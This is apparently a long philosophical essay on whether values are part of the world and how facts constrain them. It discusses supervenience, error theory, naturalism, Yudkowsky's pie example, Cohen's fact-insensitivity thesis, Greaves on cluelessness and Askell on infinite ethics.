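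Portmore's version goes further, because it uses judgements about preference that people can make without first deciding what is right. Suppose a mother's daughter has committed a serious crime, and the mother ought to turn her in. It may also seem that the mother ought to prefer the outcome in which her daughter goes free. If acts are right only when they lead to the outcome the agent ought to prefer, these two judgements can't both be true. Portmore would have her revise one or the other until they fit with her other beliefs. An opponent can say that both are true, and that the mother has to do something she has good reason to wish she hadn't done.

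## Must values themselves be part of the world?

In Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, the character Death tells his granddaughter, Susan, that children believe in small lies, such as the tooth fairy, as practice for believing in big ones, such as justice and mercy. When she protests that these aren't the same, he challenges her to grind the universe to powder, sieve it, and "show me one atom of justice, one molecule of mercy". Yudkowsky quotes the scene in *By Which It May Be Judged* and works out what Susan should have answered.

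Death's test, which grinds the world to powder and sieves it for an atom of justice, is too strict as it stands. It would not find bridges either, because a bridge is an arrangement of steel and grinding destroys arrangements. A fair trial is also an arrangement, in which a judge hears both sides and decides on the evidence. If justice is this kind of arrangement, the powder contains none because the grinding destroyed it.

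But Death could ask a harder question. Suppose Tomas, the farmer who lost his field to a bribe, finally gets a fair trial. Is it a further fact, beyond everything the judge and the witnesses do, that the trial is *good*? The trial is the thing people value, and its goodness is the value it has. The aboutness and realisation claims concern the thing valued, which may or may not happen. The location claim is that values are themselves facts or properties in the world, so it concerns the trial's goodness. Someone could reject the location claim and still care very much whether Tomas gets his trial.

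### Hare's two pictures

If goodness is a further fact, it is at least closely tied to the other facts. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued for this in 1952 with an example that Franzén quotes in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*. Two pictures, P and Q, hang side by side in a gallery. One is a replica of the other, and the same artist painted both at about the same time. Hare points out that we can say P is exactly like Q except that P is signed, but we can't say P is exactly like Q except that P is a good picture and Q is not. Anyone who heard the second claim would ask what *makes* one good and the other not.

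A signature also requires some further difference, such as ink in the corner, but anyone who knows what "signed" means knows what sort of difference to look for. Hare thought, following Moore, that no description of the paint entails by its meaning alone that a picture is good. We therefore know that something must account for the difference in goodness before we have any idea what it is. Franzén adds that the same holds for taste and humour, since it would be just as odd to say that two cocktails differ only in that one is tasty.

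Hare's argument supports supervenience, the claim that value can't differ unless something else does. It shows that denying this claim is baffling, but doesn't quite show that anyone who denies it misuses the word "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* suggests that the denial may baffle us because the claim seems so obvious that we charitably assume anyone who denies it has misunderstood. The entry also draws on Sidgwick's argument that we must accept some arbitrary variation among physical facts, but can't accept that one of two identical acts just happens to be wrong.

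### What supervenience forbids and allows

Let B(x, w) be the complete non-evaluative description of a thing or act x in a world w, including its history and surroundings, and let E(x, w) be its complete evaluative description. Philosophers distinguish two versions of the claim:

- *Weak supervenience*: if B(x, w) = B(y, w), then E(x, w) = E(y, w).
- *Strong supervenience*: if B(x, w) = B(y, v), then E(x, w) = E(y, v).

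The weak version compares things only within a single world. Unlike the strong version, it allows two worlds that are the same in every non-evaluative respect to differ in what makes an act right. In one, an act could be right if it produces the most happiness, and in the other, if it obeys Kant's principles.

Hare and Blackburn defended only the weak version. Franzén quotes a correction by James Dreier, who uses Hare's example of St Francis. No man is exactly like St Francis except that he isn't good, but it seems equally clear that there *couldn't have been* such a man. Francis himself also couldn't have been a worse person if everything he did, thought and felt had been the same.

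In both versions, a difference in value requires some other difference, but many different worlds can have the same value. In the earlier ranking by everybody's happiness, for example, it made no difference whether Ana or her neighbour was the happy one. Even a system on which all worlds are equally good satisfies strong supervenience, and so does the rule that everyone must always do what Ana wants. So supervenience excludes very few value systems. It also doesn't explain why value never varies without some other difference.

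### Blackburn's puzzle

Blackburn thought this link was a problem for anyone who takes value to be something extra. An older version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reconstructs his argument, which we can apply to Ana's promise to burn her brother's diaries unread. Let N be a complete natural description of her reading them.

1. It follows from what "wrong" means that two acts that both fit N are either both wrong or both not wrong.
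2. It doesn't follow from what "wrong" means that an act that fits N is wrong, or that it isn't. (A utilitarian and a Kantian can disagree about this although both understand the word.)
3. So, as far as the meaning goes, there could be a world in which an act fits N and is wrong, and there could be a world in which an act fits N and is not wrong.
4. But no single world could contain both acts.

This is the "ban on mixed worlds". If wrongness were a separate property that an act might have or lack, like a coat of paint on a door, it would be strange if the two kinds of act could each exist alone but never together.

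A realist, who believes that there are ethical facts, can reply that step 3 only reflects our ignorance. Someone who has forgotten how many protons a plutonium atom has can imagine that it has 100 or that it has 110. She shouldn't conclude that one plutonium atom could have 100 and another 110, because all plutonium atoms have the same number. Similarly, perhaps only one of the two worlds in step 3 is possible, though we don't know which. This reply is consistent with strong supervenience and seems sufficient to answer the puzzle about mixed worlds.

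But we can explain why plutonium atoms never differ in this way, because having a certain number of protons is what makes an atom plutonium. Similarly, nothing can be scarlet without being red, because being scarlet is one way of being red. If wrongness is distinct from everything in N, it is much harder to explain what ties it to N. McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, presses this point against non-naturalists, who think that ethical properties are of their own kind and irreducible to any others. He concludes that they have few attractive replies. Nick Zangwill suggests accepting the link as a brute fact. Every theory leaves something unexplained, but this link is an awkward thing to leave unexplained, because it involves the very property whose existence is in dispute.

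### Doubts about supervenience

Nicholas Sturgeon doubts that we can say what value is supposed to depend on without taking sides. If it depends on the *natural* facts, two worlds with the same natural facts could still differ in value, because a god might suffer in one and not in the other. If it depends on the *non-ethical* facts, the claim conflicts with the view of some philosophers who think that goodness simply is pleasantness and that two worlds could differ only in how pleasant they are. On their view, those worlds would differ in value but share all their non-ethical facts. Saying that value depends on *all* the facts is trivial, since a difference in value is itself a difference.

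Sturgeon accepts that value depends on the natural facts, but only because he is a naturalist, and he thinks that people who reject naturalism can reject this too. In response, Michael Ridge's *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience* proposes that value depends on all facts that are either non-ethical or descriptive, which would include facts about pleasantness even if pleasantness turned out to be goodness. Whether or not Ridge's formula works in every case, Sturgeon's difficulty is about how to state the dependence. He doesn't offer a convincing example of two identical acts of which only one is wrong.

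Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, argues that no available argument shows supervenience to be a conceptual truth. One possibility she thinks these arguments ignore is that an act is kind because it is considerate or thoughtful, and that we can never say what kind acts have in common without using more evaluative words like these. This may well be true, but supervenience doesn't require a shared pattern. Even if brave acts have nothing in common that we can describe neutrally, it is hard to believe that Doris acts bravely in one world and not in an exact duplicate of it.

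Alison Hills suggests that we may be unable to conceive of certain moral differences only because we find it distasteful to try. Nobody wants to imagine a world just like ours in which Hitler was a moral paragon. But we can easily imagine either that a well-meant lie is permissible or that it isn't. The reply about plutonium also applies here, since being able to imagine each answer doesn't show that both are possible.

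Gideon Rosen raises the most radical doubt. He thinks that moral laws might have been different in some very remote worlds where all the other facts are the same. Dreier objects that a mother would then be lucky that her love for her child is admirable, since the same love could have been evil. This is hard to accept, and most people would rather keep strong supervenience.

### Mackie: there is nothing to find

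In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that in making ordinary moral judgements, people claim to report objective values, which would have to be part of the fabric of the world, and that no such values exist. He concluded that these judgements are false, a view called error theory. He found such values too strange to believe in because just knowing about them would have to direct people's actions, whatever they wanted.

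For Mackie, part of what made objective values strange was their link to other facts. We say that an act is wrong because it is cruel. Mackie denied that this "because" means that "cruel" entails "wrong", so he asked what relation it does stand for and how we could detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the fair point that realists have to answer these questions, but that asking them doesn't show that realists can't.

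Hare thought there was no real issue about whether values are part of the world. He imagined two worlds, one with objective values in its fabric and one without, where people care about exactly the same things, and he could see no difference between them. Mackie answered that people in the first world would have something to back up their concerns, and could come to care about some things by discovering their value. This would be a difference in how people acquired their values, but it is hard to see why it should matter to Tomas, who wants his field back in either world.

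Error theory is compatible with the aboutness claim, because people can value fair trials whether or not fairness has any objective authority. If "good" means objectively good, the realisation claim becomes trivially true, since nothing, existing or not, is good in that sense. But the world can still contain or lack the things people value. Mackie allowed that a judge at a sheepdog trial can be right or wrong by the accepted standards. Likewise, Tomas's trial can be fair or unfair by the standards in his country's constitution. Mackie denied that anything in the world requires people to care about those standards.

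### Railton: value as a natural fact

Naturalists can reply that values were part of the world Death ground up. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew all about his body and his situation, he would want his actual, ignorant self to drink clear fluids instead. Railton holds that this is, roughly, what it is for clear fluids to be good for Lonnie. He takes moral rightness to be, again roughly, what would be rational from a point of view that counted everyone's interests equally.

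The well-informed Lonnie does not exist, but the facts about the real Lonnie's body that would explain the well-informed Lonnie's advice do. So the location claim is true on Railton's view. His view also explains supervenience, because the facts about Lonnie fix what is good for him, just as the motion of a gas's molecules fixes how hot it is. The aboutness and realisation claims hold as well, since what is good for Lonnie is that he drinks, and a bottle he never opens does him no good.

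The usual objection to naturalism is Moore's, that we can know a fully informed person would want something and still sensibly ask whether it is good. A naturalist can answer that people once sensibly asked whether heat was the motion of molecules, even though it is. A more practical problem is that a cruel man might fully understand what is rational from the impartial point of view and not care. Railton accepts that such a man may have no reason of his own to do what is right. Mackie would say that this leaves out the authority people ordinarily take morality to have.

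### Scanlon and Dworkin: truths that need no place

Ronald Dworkin thought that searches like Death's were absurd. In *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It* (1996), he imagined moral particles, called "morons", whose fields would make acts right or wrong. Nobody who thinks that torture is wrong believes in such particles, so finding none doesn't show that the judgement is false. Dworkin thought that only a moral argument could show that.

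T. M. Scanlon holds a similar view in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He thinks that subjects such as physics, mathematics and morality each have their own standards for what is true, and that a claim that meets its subject's standards needs no further support as long as it doesn't conflict with other subjects. For example, a mathematician can say that there is a prime number between six and eight without having to say where that number is located.

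Supporters of this view can explain supervenience with basic moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture someone purely for fun, which already connect something ethical with something non-ethical. If the basic truths are the same in every possible world, and every particular verdict follows from them together with the facts, then the same facts always give the same verdict. This leaves open whether the basic truths themselves rest on facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a basic moral truth is itself an unexplained necessary connection, which is what McPherson complained about. Dworkin and Scanlon have a good answer to Death, who wrongly assumed that every truth must show up in the powder, but they have less to offer someone who is puzzled by the necessary connection itself.

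Whether they accept the location claim depends on what "the world" means. Moral truths are part of the world if it means everything that is the case, but not if it means whatever has a place and causes things to happen. The aboutness and realisation claims hold on either meaning. The truth that bribery is wrong is about something judges might do, and it holds in Tomas's country as much as anywhere else, but this doesn't get him a fair trial. The same point came up with Hartmann's timeless values, although Scanlon doesn't believe in such a realm of values.

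### Blackburn: looking through our own glasses

Blackburn's own view is a form of expressivism, which holds that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it. On this view, Death finds no wrongness in the powder because "wrong" does not name an ingredient. Blackburn thinks expressivism also explains the ban on mixed worlds. We have moral attitudes in order to guide decisions, and someone who condemned only one of two acts while believing them exactly alike would not help anyone who had to choose. Critics such as Sturgeon and Zangwill reply that guiding decisions requires consistency only across cases fairly like the ones we actually face, whereas supervenience covers every possible world.

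Expressivism also seems to imply that if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong. Blackburn denies this. When we imagine people who see nothing wrong with kicking dogs, we judge them by our own attitudes and still condemn what they do. Franzén uses this reply to explain strong supervenience. He compares our attitudes to glasses we wear when we consider any possible world. Two men who are exactly alike will look alike through the same glasses, so if St Francis looks good to us, any exact duplicate of him will too.

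This explanation is better than Blackburn's because it works however remote the world is. It explains why each of us judges similar cases alike, but it leaves open whether anyone's glasses are better than anyone else's. Dreier raises the further difficulty that Blackburn also wants to be able to say that acts really have the property of being wrong, and explaining why our *judgements* follow the facts doesn't yet explain why the *property* does.

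Expressivists reject the location claim if it means that value is a further part of the world. The aboutness claim fits their view well, because disapproval of kicking dogs is directed at what happens to dogs. They can also accept the realisation claim, but they will treat it as another expression of attitude. On their view, someone who says that only real kindness is good, and not kindness that somebody merely describes, is expressing a preference for kindness that helps someone.

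### Three people and a pie

Yudkowsky thinks Susan should have told Death that when we judge the universe, we compare it with something that isn't in it. If a table holds one heap of two apples and another of three, the product of the two numbers is six, even though Death could grind up the table and the apples without finding a six.

In Yudkowsky's main example, Zaire, Yancy and Xannon find a pie at the same moment in a place nobody owns. Zaire wants the whole pie. Yancy thinks it would be fair for each to get a third. Xannon thinks it would be fair to take everyone's idea of fairness equally into account. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. Fairness can be complicated when people have worked for something, but nobody baked this pie, so he thinks fairness here is just equal division.

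In Yudkowsky's terms, "fair" names a logical function, a rule that takes a description of the situation as its input and gives a division as its output. We can write the simple version as

F(one pie, *n* people with equal claims) = 1/*n* each.

The physical facts give *n* = 3, and the function returns a third each. If Zaire grabs and eats the pie, the function still returns a third each, which is why we can call what Zaire did unfair.

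Xannon's proposal sounds more open-minded, but Yudkowsky thinks it is circular to define fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair. A little arithmetic, which is not in his essay, shows what goes wrong. Suppose Zaire calls it fair to have everything, and suppose that taking views equally into account means averaging them. If *z* is the share that Xannon's rule gives to Zaire, then

*z* = (1 + 1/3 + *z*) / 3,

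so *z* = 2/3. Zaire gets two thirds of the pie just by making an extreme claim. If all three people held Xannon's view, the equation would be *z* = (*z* + *z* + *z*) / 3, which is true whatever *z* is. The rule would then have nothing to say about how to cut the pie.

Yudkowsky thinks people may disagree about what is fair for three reasons. They may apply the same function but make a mistake, such as dividing wrongly. They may have the facts wrong, for example by believing that there are two pies or that Zaire has no feelings. Or they may attach different functions to the word "fair", in which case they want different things and don't really disagree about fairness.

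He returns to the stone tablet inscribed with what is right to argue that rightness is logical. Rewriting the tablet couldn't make it right to kill babies, and neither could rearranging any other physical thing. He concludes that rightness can't be a physical thing. He considers it logical because a truth we can't coherently imagine to be false is a logical truth.

Rearranging physical things often does change what is right. If Ana had never made her promise, for example, it might be fine for her to read the diaries. But the function stays the same, and only its inputs and outputs vary. Even so, a truth can hold in every possible world without being a truth of logic. Nothing could be gold without having 79 protons in its atoms, but people had to discover this by studying gold. Yudkowsky's thought experiment therefore supports strong supervenience, which Railton and Scanlon can also accept,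 but it doesn't show that rightness is a matter of logic.

People also object that the choice of function is arbitrary. Yudkowsky imagines a machine called Clippy that cares only about making paperclips. He says it is *really* better to save lives than to make paperclips, because "better" names a function that ranks life above paperclips. Clippy is working out what leads to more paperclips, not what is better, so it isn't mistaken about what is better. If someone asks whether our function is really the right one, Yudkowsky replies that "really" and "right" must also stand for some standard, and that this standard will be one of ours.

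This is consistent, but it has an odd result for the pie. If Zaire attaches a different function to the word "fair", then Zaire and Yancy can both speak truly when one says it is fair for Zaire to have everything and the other says it isn't. Yet they plainly disagree about something, because they can't both get the division they want. Expressivists describe this conflict better, as a clash between attitudes to the same division.

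Yudkowsky's view includes the aboutness and realisation claims. The function compares ways of dividing a pie that the three people might really share, and if Zaire has already eaten the third assigned to someone else, that person can't eat it. Yudkowsky accepts only part of the location claim. The pie and the hungry people are in the world, but the function is no more in the world than the number six is. He adds that the function can affect the world only when something in the world, such as Yancy's brain, computes it.

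### Is there a logic of fairness?

Wei Dai, another contributor to LessWrong, replied to Yudkowsky later that month in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), objecting that moral reasoning doesn't resemble logical reasoning. In a consistent system of logic, once we have checked a proof, we can accept its conclusion without worrying that somebody will prove the opposite. We have no comparable way to settle questions in ethics, where people constantly meet one argument with another. For all we know, someone who thinks about fairness is taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next.

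Suppose Zaire hasn't eaten for two days, and Yancy had to climb a cliff to reach the pie. One person hears about Zaire's hunger first, decides that need comes before everything, and then dismisses the climb. Another hears about the climb first, decides that effort deserves a reward, and then blames Zaire for not bringing food. They end up with the same facts but disagree about what is fair. If the same person could have reached either conclusion, depending on which argument came first, the word "fair" may not name a single function in that person's mind.

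One commenter answers that bad reasoning about a subject doesn't make it unfit for good reasoning. The Pythagoreans quarrelled about numbers and had no precise definition of a number, but later mathematicians gave the subject clear axioms. Perhaps moral thinkers are still at the Pythagorean stage. Dai replies that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality and that it *may* turn out to be impossible. Dai compares this to the question of which infinite sets really exist, where it isn't obvious that even careful reasoning will produce an answer.

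Yudkowsky concedes in the discussion that his moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes others share and aren't derived from axioms. He claims that these reasons have a precise description, even if nobody has written it down. Dai asks whether this means anything more than that some algorithm could describe how people think about morality, which would be equally true of how they think about literary criticism. Yudkowsky's view needs a better answer to this question. If the algorithm is simply whatever a person's brain computes, it may give different answers on different days, and if it is an ideal version of that, someone has to say which changes count as improvements.

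Dai's doubt doesn't undermine the aboutness claim, because however people arrive at their views about the pie, those views are still about who should get it. But it does make it harder to say when fairness has been *realised*. In the original story, we can check whether each person got a third. If Zaire is starving and Yancy has climbed a cliff, we can still see how much pie each of them ate, but there may be no settled answer to whether the division was fair.

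## Do facts about the world limit which values one can hold?

Nobody disputes that facts affect what a value requires in a particular case. If a group of people find a pie that nobody baked, for example, each person's fair share depends on the size of the group. But people who call a moral ideal "unrealistic" usually mean that facts count against the ideal itself. They may think that nobody could live up to it, that it rests on a factual mistake, or that nobody could ever tell which acts serve it. Some philosophers also worry that the universe may be too large for certain values to make sense.

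### What people can do

Suppose Ana promised to burn her dead brother's diaries unread, but she was in hospital with a broken hip when the landlord cleared his flat, and the men he hired read them. She couldn't get there and had no way of reaching anyone who could. Most people would say she did nothing wrong. The usual explanation is that "ought implies can", which means that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do.

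This excuses Ana, but it is still a pity that the men read the diaries. The principle limits duties but not what is good or bad. For example, nobody can prevent earthquakes, but a world without them would be better.

The limit on what is good is much wider. Suppose a head teacher wants every pupil in her school to score above the school average. This is true in no possible world, so if she cares about nothing else, all worlds fall equally short and she has no reason to prefer one to another. She could instead rank worlds by how many pupils score above average. But then the best outcome would be for one pupil to do so badly that all the others scored above average.

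Political arguments usually involve a less clear-cut kind of inability. In Tomas's country, where judges sell their verdicts, a minister might say that judges have always taken bribes and always will, so justice can't require honest ones. Estlund (2020) rejects such arguments in *Precis of Utopophobia*, holding that a theory of justice can be true even if there is little or no chance that any society will ever meet its standard. He grants for the sake of argument that ought implies can, but points out that "won't" doesn't imply "can't". For example, he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he never will.

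The minister might reply that the judges are too greedy to bring themselves to refuse. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and it would be silly for him to claim that his selfishness releases him from the duty. His excuse would be no better if every other human shared it. Estlund concludes that justice may require people to be less selfish even if selfishness is part of human nature.

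The queue is a good argument against excusing a vice merely because everybody has it. However, *Which Limitations Block Requirements?* points out that Estlund treats limits on people's understanding differently. A theory that required every shopper to work out how each purchase affects the world economy would hardly be a theory of justice for human beings. The paper argues that if limits of understanding can block a requirement, so can limits of motivation, since either may make a person fail however hard she perseveres. This seems true of some motivational limits, such as the phobias Estlund sets aside. It may be hard to say where selfishness ends and inability begins, but greedy judges are surely more like Bill than like someone with a phobia.

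Facts about how people will behave can still affect which reforms are wise. Suppose full justice requires a country to give judges jobs for life and requires the judges to be honest. If the judges will take bribes anyway, the country shouldn't give them jobs for life, because that would only make them harder to sack. Estlund makes the same point about a professor who ought to agree to review a book and then write the review. If he won't write it, he should arguably decline. But he has that duty only because he is going to neglect his duty to accept and write the review, so the original standard still applies to him.

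In a harder case, nobody seems to have neglected a duty. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would make the death agonising. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut if nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch if nobody cuts, yet many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. Estlund's solution is that it *ought to be the case* that Slice cuts and Patch stitches, although this "ought" is neither doctor's duty. Hartmann's critic would object, as before, that every obligation must be somebody's. Perhaps a simpler answer is that each doctor should be willing to help if the other is, but Estlund doubts that any account based on each doctor's own duties can succeed.

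### What principles rest on

Many principles depend on facts for their support, but Cohen (2003) argued in *Facts and principles* that not all principles can. According to *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, he defines a principle as a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do, and a fact as any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle.

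One of Cohen's examples is the principle that people ought to keep their promises. Someone might support this with the fact that people can't pursue their personal projects unless others keep promises to them. That fact is presumably a reason to keep promises because we should help other people pursue their projects. This further principle doesn't depend on the fact about promises. If broken promises never got in anyone's way, we should still help people with their projects, though by other means.

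The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which would stand even if the fact were false.
3. These explanations can't go on for ever.
4. So anyone who has principles has at least one that rests on no fact.

Suppose someone thinks we should help others with their projects because success makes them happy. Her more basic principle is that we should make people happy. If she can give no further fact to support that principle, her chain of reasons ends there. Someone else's might end with respect for people's choices. *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) quotes Cohen's claim that the argument applies to anyone's principles, correct or not, as long as she clearly grasps what they are and why she holds them.

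Where the chain ends can matter a great deal. If promises bind only because they help people pursue their projects, Ana's promise may have lapsed when her brother died, since he is no longer pursuing any. If she thinks it still binds her, she must hold some other basic principle, perhaps that people should keep their word.

Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, takes Cohen's conclusion to mean that some principles must hold independently of how the world is. Such a principle can still favour some worlds over others, as "help people pursue their projects" plainly does. This principle is also consistent with supervenience, because its verdict is the same wherever the other facts are the same. It would require nothing of anyone on a planet with no people, but finding such a planet wouldn't refute it.

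Thomas Pogge distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for it to apply. For example, "feed anyone who is starving" mentions starvation, whereas rules for treating prisoners fairly might apply only where there are prisons. He thinks Cohen would probably allow basic principles to mention facts. Cohen could then accept that ought implies can by adding "if you are able to" to the principle.

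But if basic principles can mention facts, they may be too easy to find. For any fact F that supports a principle P, "if F, then P" holds whether or not F is true. For example, "if people's projects depend on promises, people should keep their promises" only repeats that the fact supports the principle, without explaining why. In Cohen's example, the duty to help people with their projects does explain why, but it is less clear that every case has such a principle. Someone who avoids treading on a man's foot because it would hurt him may think that this reason rests on no more basic principle.

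Ypi, in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, argues that Cohen's fact-insensitive principles lead to a regress like one in Plato's *Parmenides*. Plato thought that just things are just because of a form, justice itself. But if we need a form to explain why these things are just, we may need another to explain what the things and the first form have in common, and so on forever. Similarly, if a fact can't support a principle without a second principle to connect them, we can ask what connects the second principle to the fact. Cohen can reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. But if they can stop at a principle that nothing supports, it is unclear why they can't stop one step earlier, at a fact that simply is a reason.

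Even if Cohen is right, he hasn't shown that the principles people usually argue about are independent of facts. Most disputes about taxes, prisons or speed limits concern less basic principles, which new facts can overturn. In *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, Rossi also disputes the claim that facts about feasibility and human nature don't constrain our ultimate principles.

### What people can know

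In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves examines an objection James Lenman raised against consequentialism. Suppose you stop to help an old woman across the road. You both make the rest of your journeys home at slightly different times, so you delay some strangers and hurry others. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of even a few seconds will probably mean a different child, with a different life and different descendants. Almost all the effects of your kindness are therefore unforeseeable, and some may be terrible.

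The case of the children suggests that remote effects do not fade like ripples on a pond, as J. J. C. Smart thought they did, since the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects also rarely cancel out closely enough to be ignored. If *n* independent effects are each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of *n*, averaging about 8 for a hundred effects, 80 for ten thousand and 800 for a million. The benefit to the old woman is tiny by comparison. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better consequences than another.

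But we can still compare *expected* values. Suppose there is some tiny probability *p* that helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, which would be worth −D. You have no reason to think this any likelier than a matching story in which *not* helping her leads to the dictator. If helping her is worth 1, the difference in expected value between helping and not helping is

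1 + *p*(−D) − *p*(−D) = 1.

The unforeseeable effects drop out of the calculation, however large D is, so you should help her.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if we apply it to everything. Suppose you know only that a book has a single-coloured cover. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the principle seems to make the probability of red one half, but if you list ten colours, it gives one tenth. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs restricting. Each story about the old woman has an exact counterpart, which is not true of "red" and "not red". Rejecting all such reasoning would also undermine much of medical statistics, which seems a lot to give up to avoid these contradictions.

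Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it harmless. *Complex* cluelessness arises when we have some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act will tend to be better than another's, some reason to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. We have fairly good evidence that the nets save children's lives. But saving children also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so nothing justifies giving each side a probability of one half.

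Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is worth 1, and that its effects through population are worth either +3 or −3. If *p* is the probability that they are good, the expected value is

1 + 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 2.

Donating is better than keeping the money if *p* is more than one third. If the evidence allows any value of *p* from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of donating could be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.2, so we can't say which is better.

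Greaves considers three rules for such cases. One permits any act that comes out best on some admissible probability. Giving and keeping the money would then both be permissible, but the donor's problem would be no deeper than choosing between two identical cakes. A stricter rule permits only acts that come out best on every admissible probability, so both options would be wrong. Greaves finds the third rule most promising. It makes it indeterminate whether each option is permissible, which might explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable. But she adds that decisions about careers, children and wars have the same structure, and most people make them without being paralysed, so the discomfort may have another source.

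Cluelessness about consequences is a problem for nearly everyone, not only consequentialists, because nearly everyone gives consequences some weight and so needs some idea of what they will be. It limits how far a value can guide us, but it doesn't show that the value is mistaken. If a bed net saves a child, that is good for her even if nobody can predict what her great-grandchildren will do.

### How large the world is

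These calculations also assume that we can add up the value in a world. Askell (2018) argues in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that this may be false of our world. Measurements suggest that the observable universe has no overall curvature, which fits with space being infinite. One well-supported theory of the early universe also implies infinitely many regions where life could arise. If so, there are probably infinitely many people or creatures like them.

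Totals are of little use for comparing options when they are infinite. Krister Segerberg imagined a firm that lasts for ever and must choose between earning 1 a year and earning a million a year. Both policies bring in an infinite total, but no sensible board would be indifferent between them. Nick Bostrom calls the moral version of this problem "infinitarian paralysis". If the world already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, a finite change makes no difference to either total. Someone who cared only about the total would therefore have no reason to feed a starving child.

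A natural response is to compare how each person fares. According to the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same people, and the first is better for some of them and worse for none, then the first world is better. Another attractive principle, which Askell calls Strong Anonymity, is that reshuffling the same lives among the same people leaves a world equally good, since it doesn't matter who has which life. These two principles conflict when there are infinitely many people.

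Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world w, every even-numbered person is happy, while in world v only every fourth person is. A happy life counts as 1 and any other life as 0.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World w | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| World v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

World w is better than v for persons 2, 6, 10 and so on, and worse for nobody, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But we can turn v into w by reshuffling who has which life. Person 2 gets the life that person 4 has in v, person 4 gets the life of person 8, person 6 gets the life of person 12, and so on. The odd-numbered people get the unhappy lives, in order. Everybody gets exactly one life and no life is left over, so w and v are equally good by Strong Anonymity.

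A variation on a case by Hamkins and Montero sharpens the conflict. Suppose there is one person for every integer, and each person's well-being equals their number. If everyone's well-being rises by one, every person gains, yet the new world contains exactly the same levels of well-being as the old one.

Hamkins and Montero would give up the Pareto principle, but Askell reports that most theorists prefer to limit anonymity to reshuffles of finitely many lives. This removes the contradiction, because a finite reshuffle that makes one person better off must make another worse off. It also seems the more reasonable choice, since w is better for the people who are happy only in that world.

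We could also compare the shares of people who are happy, which are half in w and a quarter in v, but these shares depend on the order in which we count people. If we take the people in w in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, only a third of them are happy. For worlds where different people are happy, changing the order can reverse which world has the larger share, and people have no natural order.

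We could instead count outwards from some point in space, or moment by moment, but the result can conflict with how people's lives go. Imagine immortal people spread through infinite space. At first they are all happy, but a sphere of suffering grows from one point, and everyone it reaches suffers for ever. In a second world, everyone starts out miserable, and a growing sphere makes everyone it reaches happy for ever. At every moment, the first world has infinitely many happy people and only finitely many suffering. But each person there is happy for a while and then suffers for ever, so everyone would be better off in the second world. Askell and Larry Temkin both rank the worlds by how people's lives go, and it is hard to see what the happy moments are worth if nobody has a good life.

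Askell's main result is that even the Pareto principle leaves most infinite worlds unranked. A simplified case with three worlds and a population divided into four infinite groups, A, B, C and D, shows why.

- In w₁, groups A and B are happy.
- In w₂, groups B and C are happy.
- In w₃, groups A and B are happy, and so is Dan, who belongs to group D.

Suppose w₁ is at least as good as w₂. Infinitely many people are happy only in w₁, infinitely many only in w₂, infinitely many in both and infinitely many in neither. The same is true of w₂ and w₃, because adding or removing one person doesn't change the size of an infinite group. If only this pattern matters, and not who is who, then w₂ must also be at least as good as w₃, so w₁ is at least as good as w₃. But w₃ is better than w₁, because it is better for Dan and worse for nobody. So w₁ can't be at least as good as w₂. By the same reasoning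 with A and C exchanged, w₂ isn't at least as good as w₁. The two worlds are therefore incomparable.

*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) accepts that no complete ranking can satisfy both principles, and examines whether any ranking compares as many worlds as they allow. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a blog post about Askell's thesis, the economist Tyler Cowen says that giving him chocolate ice cream seems to make him better off, whatever is going on in the rest of the cosmos. The Pareto principle implies that the world is then better too, provided nobody else is affected. But if small acts change who is born from then on, the ice cream may make things better for infinitely many people and worse for infinitely many others, and then the principle does not determine whether the world is better.

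Bostrom considered judging an act only by the changes it causes. If you can affect only a finite part of the universe, you can add up the gains and losses there and ignore the rest. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, are fairly optimistic about this approach but think acts with infinite predictable effects still create substantial unresolved problems.

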